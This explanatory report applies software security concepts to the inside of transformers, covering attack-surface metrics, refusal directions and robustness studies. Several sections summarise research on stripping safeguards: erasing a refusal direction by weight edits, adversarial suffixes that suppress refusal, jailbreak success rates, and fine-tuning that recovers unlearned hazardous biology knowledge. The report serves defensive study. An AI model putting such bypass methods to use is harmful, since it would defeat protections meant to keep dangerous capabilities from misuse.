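# Attack surface, least privilege and defense in depth applied to the inside of neural networks

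## The security terms and the parts of a neural network

Computer security concerns who may use or modify a computer and the information in it. The attack surface is the part of a system that an attacker can use to send data in, get data out or cause damage. Least privilege is the principle that each program and user should have only the privileges needed for their job. Compartments keep damage in one part of a system from spreading to the rest, and defense in depth means using several different protections so that one can catch what another misses. Engineers developed these ideas for systems that people had designed piece by piece.

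A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training, which adjusts its numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. AI developers have applied security terms to these networks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy partly in these terms. The strategy's defense in depth against misuse consists of training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting who gets access. Most of these measures are outside the network, and it is much less clear what the security terms mean inside it.

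The security terms normally assume a system made of separate parts, such as a mail server. Dovecot, an open-source mail server, uses a separate process for each task. A login process handles new connections, an authentication process checks the password, and a mail process opens the mailbox with the rights of the logged-in user. Someone worried about the login code can find it, read it, list what the operating system lets it do, and replace it.

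A language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, has no file that holds its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) came closest to locating this tendency in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction in the model's internal numbers that governed refusal. When they erased it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. But a direction is a pattern across thousands of numbers, and every layer of the network can contribute to it.

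*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also found more than one refusal direction. It computed directions for eleven sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Erasing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent on several kinds of request unrelated to safety, though erasing a direction averaged over all eleven sets suppressed refusal broadly. Refusal evidently has structure that researchers can identify and manipulate, but it still isn't a listed component of the network.

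### The security vocabulary

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can access. For Dovecot, the attacker might be a stranger on the internet who wants to read other people's mail and can send any data to the login process. A rogue administrator calls for a different threat model, and a protection that stops the stranger may do nothing against the administrator. For AI misuse, Shah and colleagues ask what the system can do, what an attacker would do with those capabilities and what kinds of attacker might be involved.

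A privilege is permission for a user or part of a system to take an action or access something. Dovecot's login process runs under an account with no special access, inside a directory it cannot write to. The master process starts the others and runs as root, the Unix account with every privilege, so the developers try to minimize what it does. They concede that the ordinary Unix security model still lets the login process do much more than it needs to, so even this carefully divided software only approximates least privilege.

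A trust boundary is a line at which a system checks data or requests because its designers trust the two sides differently. One runs between Dovecot's login and authentication processes. An attacker who runs their own code inside a login process still cannot log in without a valid username and password, and the mail process confirms each login directly with the authentication process.

A compartment is a part sealed off so that damage to it does not spread. By default, each Dovecot login process serves one connection and then exits, so an attacker who breaks into it finds nobody else's data there. Administrators can switch to a faster mode in which one process serves many connections, but the same bug would then expose more users. Dovecot's *Login Processes* page warns that a security hole in this mode would let an attacker watch other users log in and steal their passwords.

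Much of this thinking goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door who checks authority. They explained that such a design is hard to get right because it must prevent *all* unauthorised use, and proving that it does requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they offered eight design principles.

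| Principle | What it asks of a designer |
| --- | --- |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Deny access unless a rule grants it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object |
| Open design | Rely on secret keys, never on attackers' ignorance of the design |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys and keep them apart |
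| Least privilege | Give each program and user only what the job needs |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that users share |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly |

Saltzer and Schroeder defined least privilege as the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to examine when someone has misused a privilege. It also gives designers a basis for deciding where to put "firewalls". They treated a violation of any of their eight principles as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to look at the design again, but they did not regard the principles as absolute rules.

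Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had already credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer put it more strictly, saying that a designer should make even *potential* unnecessary connections impossible. In his example from Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, a program in the most privileged layer could access only the variables it declared, unless one of them was a pointer, which let it access any data in that layer. To certify one component, an auditor therefore had to inspect every program in that layer that used pointers.

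### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of near-identical layers. A transformer's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. They are fixed by training and stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the internal numbers it computes anew each time it processes an input.

The computation starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers, of which GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the vectors of some tokens to the vectors of others. The MLP block works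 on each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by weights again. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector x of one token:

y = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

new x = y + MLP(y)

Both blocks add their result to what was there before. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer. All the layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

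The residual stream makes it hard to isolate parts of the network or control access between them. Whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there until another layer cancels it, and any later layer can read it. Saltzer complained of a similar situation in Multics, where a pointer made everything accessible. Some separation is possible because the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can easily write to different parts of the space and never interact, but the architecture doesn't require them to.

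Many neurons (the individual computing units of an MLP block) also share the stream's relatively few dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one and have to pass their results to just as many neurons above. The stream's coordinates, unlike the byte at a known address in memory, have no meaning by themselves, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically.

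Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on new data. Developers of chat models first train a network to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, so the ability to refuse is not a separate module, as a new login process would be.

### Features, distributed representation and superposition

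Researchers describe what a network's activations mean in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the harmfulness of a request. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. They measure how strongly it is present by taking the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

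Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described two ways a network can represent items. In a local representation each item has its own unit, while in a distributed representation each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. An ordinary computer memory stores an item at an address, but each connection in a distributed network helps store many patterns, so, they wrote, it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where one memory is stored.

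Their example was a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections that the chimpanzee pattern uses, and because the gorilla pattern uses many of the same ones, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. This spread from one item to others is very useful generalisation when the items are alike, but it causes errors when they are unrelated.

Hinton and colleagues still expected a network to have separate modules for very different jobs, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A network with distributed storage may therefore have separate parts, but researchers have to find them by experiment.

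Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress many artificial features into few dimensions and then recover them. When most features were active at once, the networks kept only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When each feature was rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

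The smallest interesting case has three equally important features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature gets two thirds of a dimension by the measure that Elhage and colleagues use. The network adds up the directions of the active features, takes the dot product of the sum with each feature's direction, and sets negative results to zero.

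| Active features | Raw reading of A, B, C | After removing negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readings are exact. With two, each reads at half strength, and with all three, the signals cancel and every reading is zero. This effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference, and a network can tolerate it as long as its features seldom occur together. The triangle also shows how editing one feature can change the reading of another. If someone erases A's direction from the space, B keeps only its vertical part and reads 0.75 instead of 1, even though the edit was meant to affect only A.

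How far the picture holds for large models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. They also offered only preliminary evidence of a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features must settle into regular geometric arrangements of this kind if a network uses its full capacity, but the networks it solves in this way are also toy ones.

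There is also no complete map of a large model to check against. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team had shifted much of its effort to work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was also turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

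### Three readings of "the attack surface of model weights"

The "attack surface" of a model's weights can mean the weights as a file an attacker can steal, the weights as data an attacker can alter, or the network's internals, which an attacker can reach through inputs.

Theft of a model's weights raises the same questions as theft of any other valuable file, such as which machines hold it and who has the credentials. What the weights compute hardly matters. Shah and colleagues likewise treat security against theft separately from the measures that govern how people use a model, and one of their aims is to limit how many people can access the weights on their own. Theft is therefore set aside here, except for the fact that a thief has a copy he can alter, as does anyone who downloads an openly published model.

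Alteration does depend on what the weights compute. Arditi and colleagues showed that a simple edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as erasing the refusal direction while the model runs. The edit required no further training and no examples of harmful answers, only sets of harmful and harmless requests from which to compute the direction, and it left the model's other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning can also remove refusal. In the 1975 scheme, either change would be unauthorised modification of stored information, although no access control protects the weights of a downloaded copy, because the attacker controls the computer that holds it.

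An attacker who works through inputs changes the model's activations by typing text, without changing its weights. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that an attacker appends to a request to get past a refusal, suppress the same refusal direction that the weight edit removes. Such an attacker is usually allowed to send text to the model. Saltzer and Schroeder had already written that the biggest complication in systems open to remote users is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

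The rest of this report covers the two readings that concern the inside of a network: alteration and attack through inputs. Both can produce the same internal change, but they belong to different threat models. A filter on incoming text may stop an adversarial suffix, but it won't stop someone who has the weights on their own machine and can run the model without the filter.

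## How attack surface is defined and measured in software

The idea of measuring an attack surface comes from Michael Howard of Microsoft, who wanted to compare versions of Windows. In early 2003 he listed 17 features that give attackers a likely way in, such as open network sockets, weak file permissions and enabled guest accounts. He gave each feature a weight, added up the weighted counts for a running copy of Windows, and called the total the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

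Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), turned this count into a more general notion. They were unhappy with the usual ways to compare the security of two releases. A count of known bugs misses the bugs nobody has found, and it treats a harmless bug like a disastrous one. A count of security advisories ignores how the owner has configured the machine. They proposed to count opportunities for attack instead, and sorted these along three dimensions:

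- Targets and enablers are the programs and data that an attacker wants to control, or uses on the way to something else.
- Channels and protocols are the connections through which the attacker reaches them, and the rules for communicating over those connections.
- Access rights determine who may do what to each program, file or channel.

One example is a flaw in the part of Windows that displays web pages. This code was meant to display embedded objects of any length, but an object longer than 512 bytes could make it run an attacker's code. An attacker could exploit the flaw by luring the victim to a website or by sending an email, because the browser and the mail program used the same display code. The flaw would therefore add one to a count of bugs, even though it creates two opportunities for attack.

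The weights in Howard's formula reflect access rights only roughly. A Windows service adds 0.4 to the total, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator, for a maximum of 2.1. When Howard and colleagues applied Microsoft's security checklist to Windows NT 4.0 with its web server installed, the total fell from 598.3 to 395.4. The same checklist lowered the Windows 2000 total only from 342.2 to 305.1. Howard and colleagues noted that the Code Red worm of 2001 had not affected machines locked down this way.

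Howard and colleagues insisted that attack surface scores are relative. They should be used only to compare similar systems, preferably versions of the same one, and the systems must face the same threat model. Howard and colleagues warned against using the scores to rank Windows against Linux, since the two have different features to count and different threat models. They also distrusted the total score, because it adds sockets to user accounts as if they had the same unit. If one system has ten open sockets and no weak accounts, and another has ten weak accounts and no open sockets, equal weights would give them the same total even though they are exposed in different ways.

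### Entry points, exit points and the damage-effort ratio

Howard's list drew on past attacks, so it could miss a kind of feature that nobody had attacked yet. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced the list with a definition based on the movement of data. Its premise is that an attacker has to send data into a system or get data out of it, so the attack surface is whatever makes that possible. The definition leaves out side-channel attacks, such as inferring a secret from how long a computation takes.

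Their basic unit is the method, or function, a piece of code that takes inputs and returns results. A method is a direct entry point if it receives data from outside the system. This happens when a user or another system calls it with input, when it reads a stored file, or when it calls another system and gets an answer.

A method is an indirect entry point if it receives outside data, as an input or a returned result, from a direct entry point or another indirect entry point. Suppose a web server has a method that accepts a username and password and passes them to a second method, which checks them. The second method is an indirect entry point even though outsiders cannot call it. If it passes the username to a third method that looks up the account, the third is also an indirect entry point, as is any later method that receives the data. Exit points are methods that send data out of the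 system, directly or through other methods.

The attack surface is a triple (M, C, I). M is the set of entry and exit points, and C is the set of channels, such as network sockets. I is the set of untrusted data items. These are persistent data, such as configuration files, that the system's direct entry points read or its direct exit points write. An attacker who can change such a file can send data into the system without connecting to it.

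Manadhata and colleagues considered a plain count of these things misleading, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. They weighted each one by a ratio:

contribution = damage potential / effort

A method's damage potential is the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes it over gains that privilege. Effort is the access rights an attacker needs to use the method. A method that runs as root and accepts data from anyone therefore has a high ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential depends on the protocol for a channel and on the type of data for a data item, and effort again depends on access rights.

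The measurement has three steps:

1. List the entry and exit points, the channels and the untrusted data items.
2. Assign numbers to the privileges, access rights, protocols and data types, and compute each item's ratio.
3. Add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data.

The result is three numbers, which avoids the problem of adding sockets to accounts.

### Two mail servers

Manadhata and colleagues measured the attack surfaces of two open-source mail servers, Cyrus and Courier, each with about 33,000 lines of relevant code. They counted any method that called a standard input routine as a direct entry point, and any that called an output routine as a direct exit point. They marked where in the code users log in and where the program changes its privileges, then used a tool to trace which methods call which.

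They gave root privilege the value 5, Cyrus's special account 4 and an ordinary user 3. For access rights, an administrator's were worth 4 and a logged-in user's 3, while anonymous access and access without logging in were both worth 1. The method scores follow from their counts:

| Server | Runs with privilege | Attacker needs | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
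| Cyrus | cyrus account | no login | 40 | 4/1 | 160.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus account | anonymous login | 35 | 4/1 | 140.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus account | user login | 35 | 4/3 | 46.67 |
| Cyrus | cyrus account | administrator login | 37 | 4/4 | 37.00 |
| Courier | root | no login | 56 | 5/1 | 280.00 |
| Courier | root | user login | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | ordinary user | user login | 142 | 3/3 | 142.00 |

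Manadhata and colleagues give Cyrus a total of 383.60 and Courier a total of 522.00, but the contributions add up to 383.67 and 473.67. The Courier discrepancy is apparently an arithmetic error. Courier has the larger score either way. Most of its score comes from the 56 entry and exit points that run as root and are open to anyone, although these are only a quarter of all its entry and exit points.

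Cyrus also scored lower for data (66.50 to Courier's 72.13), while Courier scored lower for channels (2.25 to 3.25). Manadhata and colleagues therefore suggest Cyrus to an administrator who fears that an attacker will gain higher privileges on the machine, and Courier to one who wants few open channels.

The method score also depends on the threat model. Golubitsky examined the same two servers in *Toward an Automated Vulnerability Comparison of Open Source IMAP Servers* (2005) and pointed out that nearly all of Cyrus runs under one account without root privilege. Breaking into Cyrus should therefore never give an attacker root, but any flaw that lets an attacker run code exposes everyone's mail. An administrator who cares mainly about the mail might rate that account as highly as root. Raising the account's value from 4 to 5 increases Cyrus's score to 479.58, slightly above Courier's 473.67.

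### How the numbers can reverse a ranking

Manadhata and colleagues found a similar reversal with two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. They changed the gaps between privilege levels and between access rights but kept the order of each.

| Privilege values, lowest to highest | Access values, lowest to highest | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 5, 7 | 1, 18, 35 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
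| 3, 20, 37 | 1, 7, 13 | 1785.3 | 1672.1 |

Wu-FTPD has the larger attack surface in the first row and ProFTPD in the second, though neither server's code changes. The order changes because 39 of ProFTPD's entry and exit points run under a special account ranked between an ordinary user and root, and raising the value of that level from 5 to 20 quadruples their contribution. Wu-FTPD has no entry or exit points at that level, and the value of its methods with ordinary user privilege stays at 3.

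Manadhata and colleagues recommend a medium gap between privilege levels, so that both privileges and access rights affect the result. Even in that range, the ranking of these two servers depends on the values chosen for access rights. The ranking of the mail servers was less sensitive to the choice of values. With evenly spaced levels, Courier had the larger score for almost every choice because it has many more entry and exit points.

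### Whether the measure predicts vulnerabilities

The measure doesn't account for code quality, so a carefully written program and a careless one get the same score if they have the same entry points, privileges and access rights. Manadhata and colleagues state that a large score doesn't imply many vulnerabilities, and a small score doesn't imply few. A larger score is supposed to mean that an attacker can exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more damage.

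The Sasser worm shows why it is useful to limit who can reach an interface. It exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, so the worm did not affect that version.

Twenty experienced Linux administrators answered a survey meant to validate the measurement method. Nearly all agreed that methods, channels and data were the right things to measure, and 70 percent accepted the damage-effort ratio as an indicator of how likely an attacker is to use one of them. The administrators were much less sure that a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicated potential damage.

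Manadhata and colleagues also analysed 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins. Microsoft's severity ratings tended to be higher when the vulnerable method had more privilege and lower when an attacker needed more access rights. This supports their choice of attributes, but Microsoft bases its ratings on impact and difficulty of exploitation, which are very close to damage potential and effort. The analysis can't show whether systems with higher scores suffer more attacks, which the researchers left to future work.

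Golubitsky counted seven publicly reported vulnerabilities in the Cyrus mail server and four in Courier up to December 2004, although Cyrus had the lower method score. These counts are too small to settle much, and Cyrus had been in development for four years longer. After inspecting the software by hand, Golubitsky thought Cyrus was probably more secure.

If everything else is equal, a smaller attack surface should mean fewer successful attacks. Heumann, Keller and Türpe explain in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application* that this link may not appear in practice, because code quality, security mechanisms and users' behaviour also vary. Sometimes a reduction is harmful. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which shrinks the attack surface without necessarily improving security.

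*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) provides better evidence that vulnerabilities cluster in exposed code. It used crash records to estimate which parts of Windows 8 were exposed. The method selected 48.4 percent of the program files, and these contained 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities. A security team could therefore set aside about half the files, but would still have a lot of code to inspect.

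Munaiah and Meneely, in *Beyond the Attack Surface* (2016), mapped the calls between functions in FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They then measured how many steps separated each function from the entry points. Functions that later needed a security fix were closer to the entry points in 15 of 16 FFmpeg releases and all 7 Wireshark releases.

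Predicting which functions were vulnerable was much harder. Munaiah and Meneely built a model that combined their measures with code size and the number of calls between functions. In FFmpeg, it found 55 percent of the vulnerable functions, but only 1.6 percent of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. In Wireshark, the figures were 60 percent and 3.3 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of FFmpeg's functions had needed a security fix, so most warnings were bound to be false alarms.

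They also criticised measuring only a system's perimeter. A castle's inner courtyard may be risky because several routes meet there, and a renovation inside can open a new route without adding a gate. Similarly, one new call deep inside a program can connect two parts that were previously separate.

### Later uses of the term

Later work has used the term more loosely. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021) cites a literature review that sorted definitions into six categories: methods, adversaries, flows, features, barriers and reachable vulnerabilities. The last category conflicts with the 2007 definition, which by design includes entry points whether or not they have a known flaw.

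The ratio has changed too. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025), a study of the software that moves assets between blockchains, divides an attack's expected damage by the effort it requires. An attack counts as 1 if the result is greater than 1 and as 0 otherwise, so the total is the number of attacks worth the effort.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) applies a different formula to the software around an AI agent. For each interface, it multiplies the measured probability of a successful attack by the privilege gained, how long the weakness remains exploitable and the importance of what the attacker reaches. The probability depends on the attacker specified, whereas Manadhata and colleagues wanted a score that developers could calculate from the design alone, without assumptions about an attacker's abilities.

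### What the measure presupposes

The 2007 measure only works if someone can list the system's parts, which was difficult even for ordinary software. Manadhata and colleagues had to observe the servers while they ran to find their channels and files, and they warned that this method could miss some. Golubitsky found 896 places where a third mail server, UW-IMAP, made an external call involving files or channels, and concluded that counting these places automatically was still an unsolved problem.

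The result also depends on what counts as a part. Golubitsky noted that each mail server received all its remote input through one main function, so counting only the code an attacker could call directly gave a total of one per server. Following the calls from that function produced several hundred lines of output for each program.

Identifying those indirect entry points requires tracing outside data from one method to the next. Manadhata and colleagues had no tool that could do this fully, so they found only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and did not identify any in the file-transfer servers. They acknowledged that their scores were therefore too low. If outside data reaches every method, the whole program belongs to the attack surface, and listing entry points no longer separates exposed parts from protected ones.

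Finally, privileges and access rights have to differ between parts. In Cyrus, every method runs with the same privilege, so methods differ only in their access rights. If the access rights were also the same, every method would have the same ratio, and the score would depend only on the number of methods.

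## What counts as attack surface inside a transformer

A transformer's parts are easy to list, but the 2007 measure cannot distinguish between them, because outside data reaches all of them and they have the same privileges and access rights. The calculation below extends the method of Manadhata and colleagues to neural networks, which they did not consider, so it is not a published measurement.

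The example is Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights and 6 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads and one MLP block. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) introduced models of eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order so that researchers could study the effects of size.

### The three measuring steps applied to Pythia-70M

The first step is to list the entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data. The token embedding, a table that turns each token into a vector, is a direct entry point because it receives the user's text. It puts the vectors into the residual stream, which every layer reads. The attention heads and MLP block of the first layer are indirect entry points because they receive outside data through the embedding. The other five layers read the same stream with the earlier layers' outputs added, so all 48 heads and all 6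 MLP blocks are indirect entry points.

The final weights, which produce the next-token probabilities, are a direct exit point. Anything a head or MLP block adds to the stream can reach them, so each of the 54 heads and MLP blocks is also an indirect exit point. With the embedding and the final weights, the list has 56 parts, which make up the whole network apart from some rescaling.

The text interface is the only channel, and the weights file is the main persistent data item. The file is untrusted if an attacker can write to it, as with a downloaded copy, but not if a company keeps it on its own servers.

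The second step is to compute each part's ratio of damage potential to effort. All 56 parts of Pythia-70M run inside one process with that process's privileges, and nothing in the network checks what a head may read or write. The access rights are also the same for every part, because anyone allowed to send text can reach them all. If the privilege has value p and the access rights have value e, each part contributes p/e.

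The third step is to add up the ratios, which gives 56 × p/e. Because p and e describe the process and its users, the only part of the score that comes from the network is 56, the number of components.

The architecture does restrict the flow of data in one way, since a head can copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Later text therefore cannot alter the vectors of earlier text. This removes nothing from the list, because the model computes its answer at the last token, where all the earlier text can have an effect.

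Heads also differ in which parts of the stream they use. *Talking Heads* found that language models write some features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. One could weight each head by how strongly it responds to the attacker's text. But that response is learned and depends on the input. Unlike an access right, it is not a limit that the system enforces, so a different input could produce a stronger response.

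The count also depends on which parts of the model are treated as components. The table gives two counts for the Pythia models. Both exclude the embedding and the final weights. The neuron counts assume the usual four neurons per dimension of the residual stream.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 54 | 12,288 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 156 | 36,864 |
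| 410M | 24 | 16 | 408 | 98,304 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 144 | 131,072 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 408 | 196,608 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 327,680 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 524,288 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,476 | 737,280 |

The 1.0B model has about a third of the attack surface of the 410M model if we count heads and blocks, but a third more if we count neurons. The definition gives no reason to prefer either count.

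### Component counts and measured robustness

A component count could still be useful if models with more components were easier to attack. Larger models usually have more components, so studies of how robustness changes with model size provide a rough test of this.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models of ten sizes and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned most of the models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, and then added a short adversarial string to each text. The attack success rate was the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the model got wrong after it.

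On film reviews, larger Pythia models were much more robust. The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against the 6.9B model than against the 160M model. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, except that larger models were consistently more robust when the task was to refuse harmful questions. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those particular models had received.

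Adversarial training reduced the success of attacks more reliably than increasing model size did. In this method, developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. The model has the same components before and after, so counting them cannot show the improvement.

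Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. At every model size they studied, doubling both sides' computation helped the attacker more than the defender. This gap shrank as models grew, so the defender might have the advantage with sufficiently large models. Models of every size lost most of the benefit of adversarial training when the attacker put the adversarial string at the start of the text instead of the end.

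Newer results don't show a consistent effect of model size either. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven chat models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. Larger models tended to be more robust, but with so few models the correlation could easily be due to chance (−0.64, p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 30.8 percent of the time against Llama-3.2 with 3 billion weights and 17.2 percent against Llama-3 with 8 billion, but 62.0 percent against Mistral with 7 billion.

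*JailBound* (2026) found that mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in three model families. Attacks succeeded more often on the 14B model in Qwen2.5, the 9B model in Qwen3.5 and the 12B model in Gemma than on the smaller and larger models tested in each family.

Increasing a model's size improves robustness more consistently when nobody is searching for the worst input. *FLUKE* (2025) made small changes to mathematics problems and measured how often they affected three Llama-3.1 models. Spelling changes affected the 8B model 10 percent of the time and the 70B and 405B models 2 percent of the time. Negation affected the three models 22, 17 and 18 percent of the time, from smallest to largest. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split words into unusual tokens. On multilingual mathematics problems, this reduced performance by 21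 percent for a 4B model and 16 percent for a 14B model, although the two did about equally well on normally split text.

A component count can therefore rank two models, but the ranking is little help in judging which is easier to attack. Building a smaller network reduces the count, but there is no evidence that this helps, and in the film-review test the smaller networks were much weaker. The software measure doesn't account for code quality, and a component count similarly leaves out what training has done to the weights, which is the only difference between two networks with the same architecture.

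### Attack surface as a level of access

Another way to define the surface is by what an attacker can change. This doesn't require dividing the network into components.

| What the attacker can change | Who might have this access |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | A user of a chat service, or the writer of an email or web page that the model reads |
| Activations | Someone who controls images or documents that the system inserts as vectors |
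| Weights | Anyone with a copy of the model, or to a lesser extent a customer who may fine-tune it |
| Training data | Someone whose text the developer collects |

The first three levels form a rough order. An attacker who can set the activations after the embedding can imitate any text, and one who has the weights can run the model and set its activations too. Training data fits the order less well, since someone who contributes a web page may never use the model. Critics also argue that it reverses the idea of an attack surface. Fine-tuning services make data and weights harder to separate, because a customer supplies examples and the company's computers change the weights.

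Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks at the first three levels. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, and used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case knowledge of biology that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had released, which made 65 models with the same architecture and therefore the same number of components.

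Each model underwent eleven attacks. Five used only inputs, two changed activations, and four changed weights. The weight attacks included fine-tuning on biology papers, fine-tuning on unrelated text, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero. A multiple-choice biology test, on which random guessing would score about 25 percent, then measured how much knowledge the model could use. The table shows results for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods.

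| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best activation or weight attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

How the defenses rank depends on the attacker's level of access. Representation rerouting resisted attacks through inputs better than random misdirection did, but was worse at resisting changes to activations or weights. The model trained for tamper resistance did best against tampering, but it was barely fluent and scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

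Fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps and 128 examples for every method that preserved the model's general abilities. A single step raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights, even where input attacks had recovered almost none of it.

### What tampering says about inputs

Che and colleagues also wanted to know whether evaluators could use tampering to anticipate undiscovered input attacks. Evaluators cannot try every input, because Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 strings of just 20 tokens. Testing inputs finds some failures but may miss the worst one.

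The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried an attack whose details it had kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. So if fine-tuning recovers little, input attacks will probably recover little too. But a model that resists input attacks may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, since fine-tuning brought the score under representation rerouting close to the original while input attacks barely changed it.

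Milder tampering (changing activations, pruning weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text) was better at predicting which models were vulnerable to input attacks. Che and colleagues used sets of four attacks to predict a model's worst result against input attacks, and the correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the set included tampering attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in success across the eleven attacks, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses.

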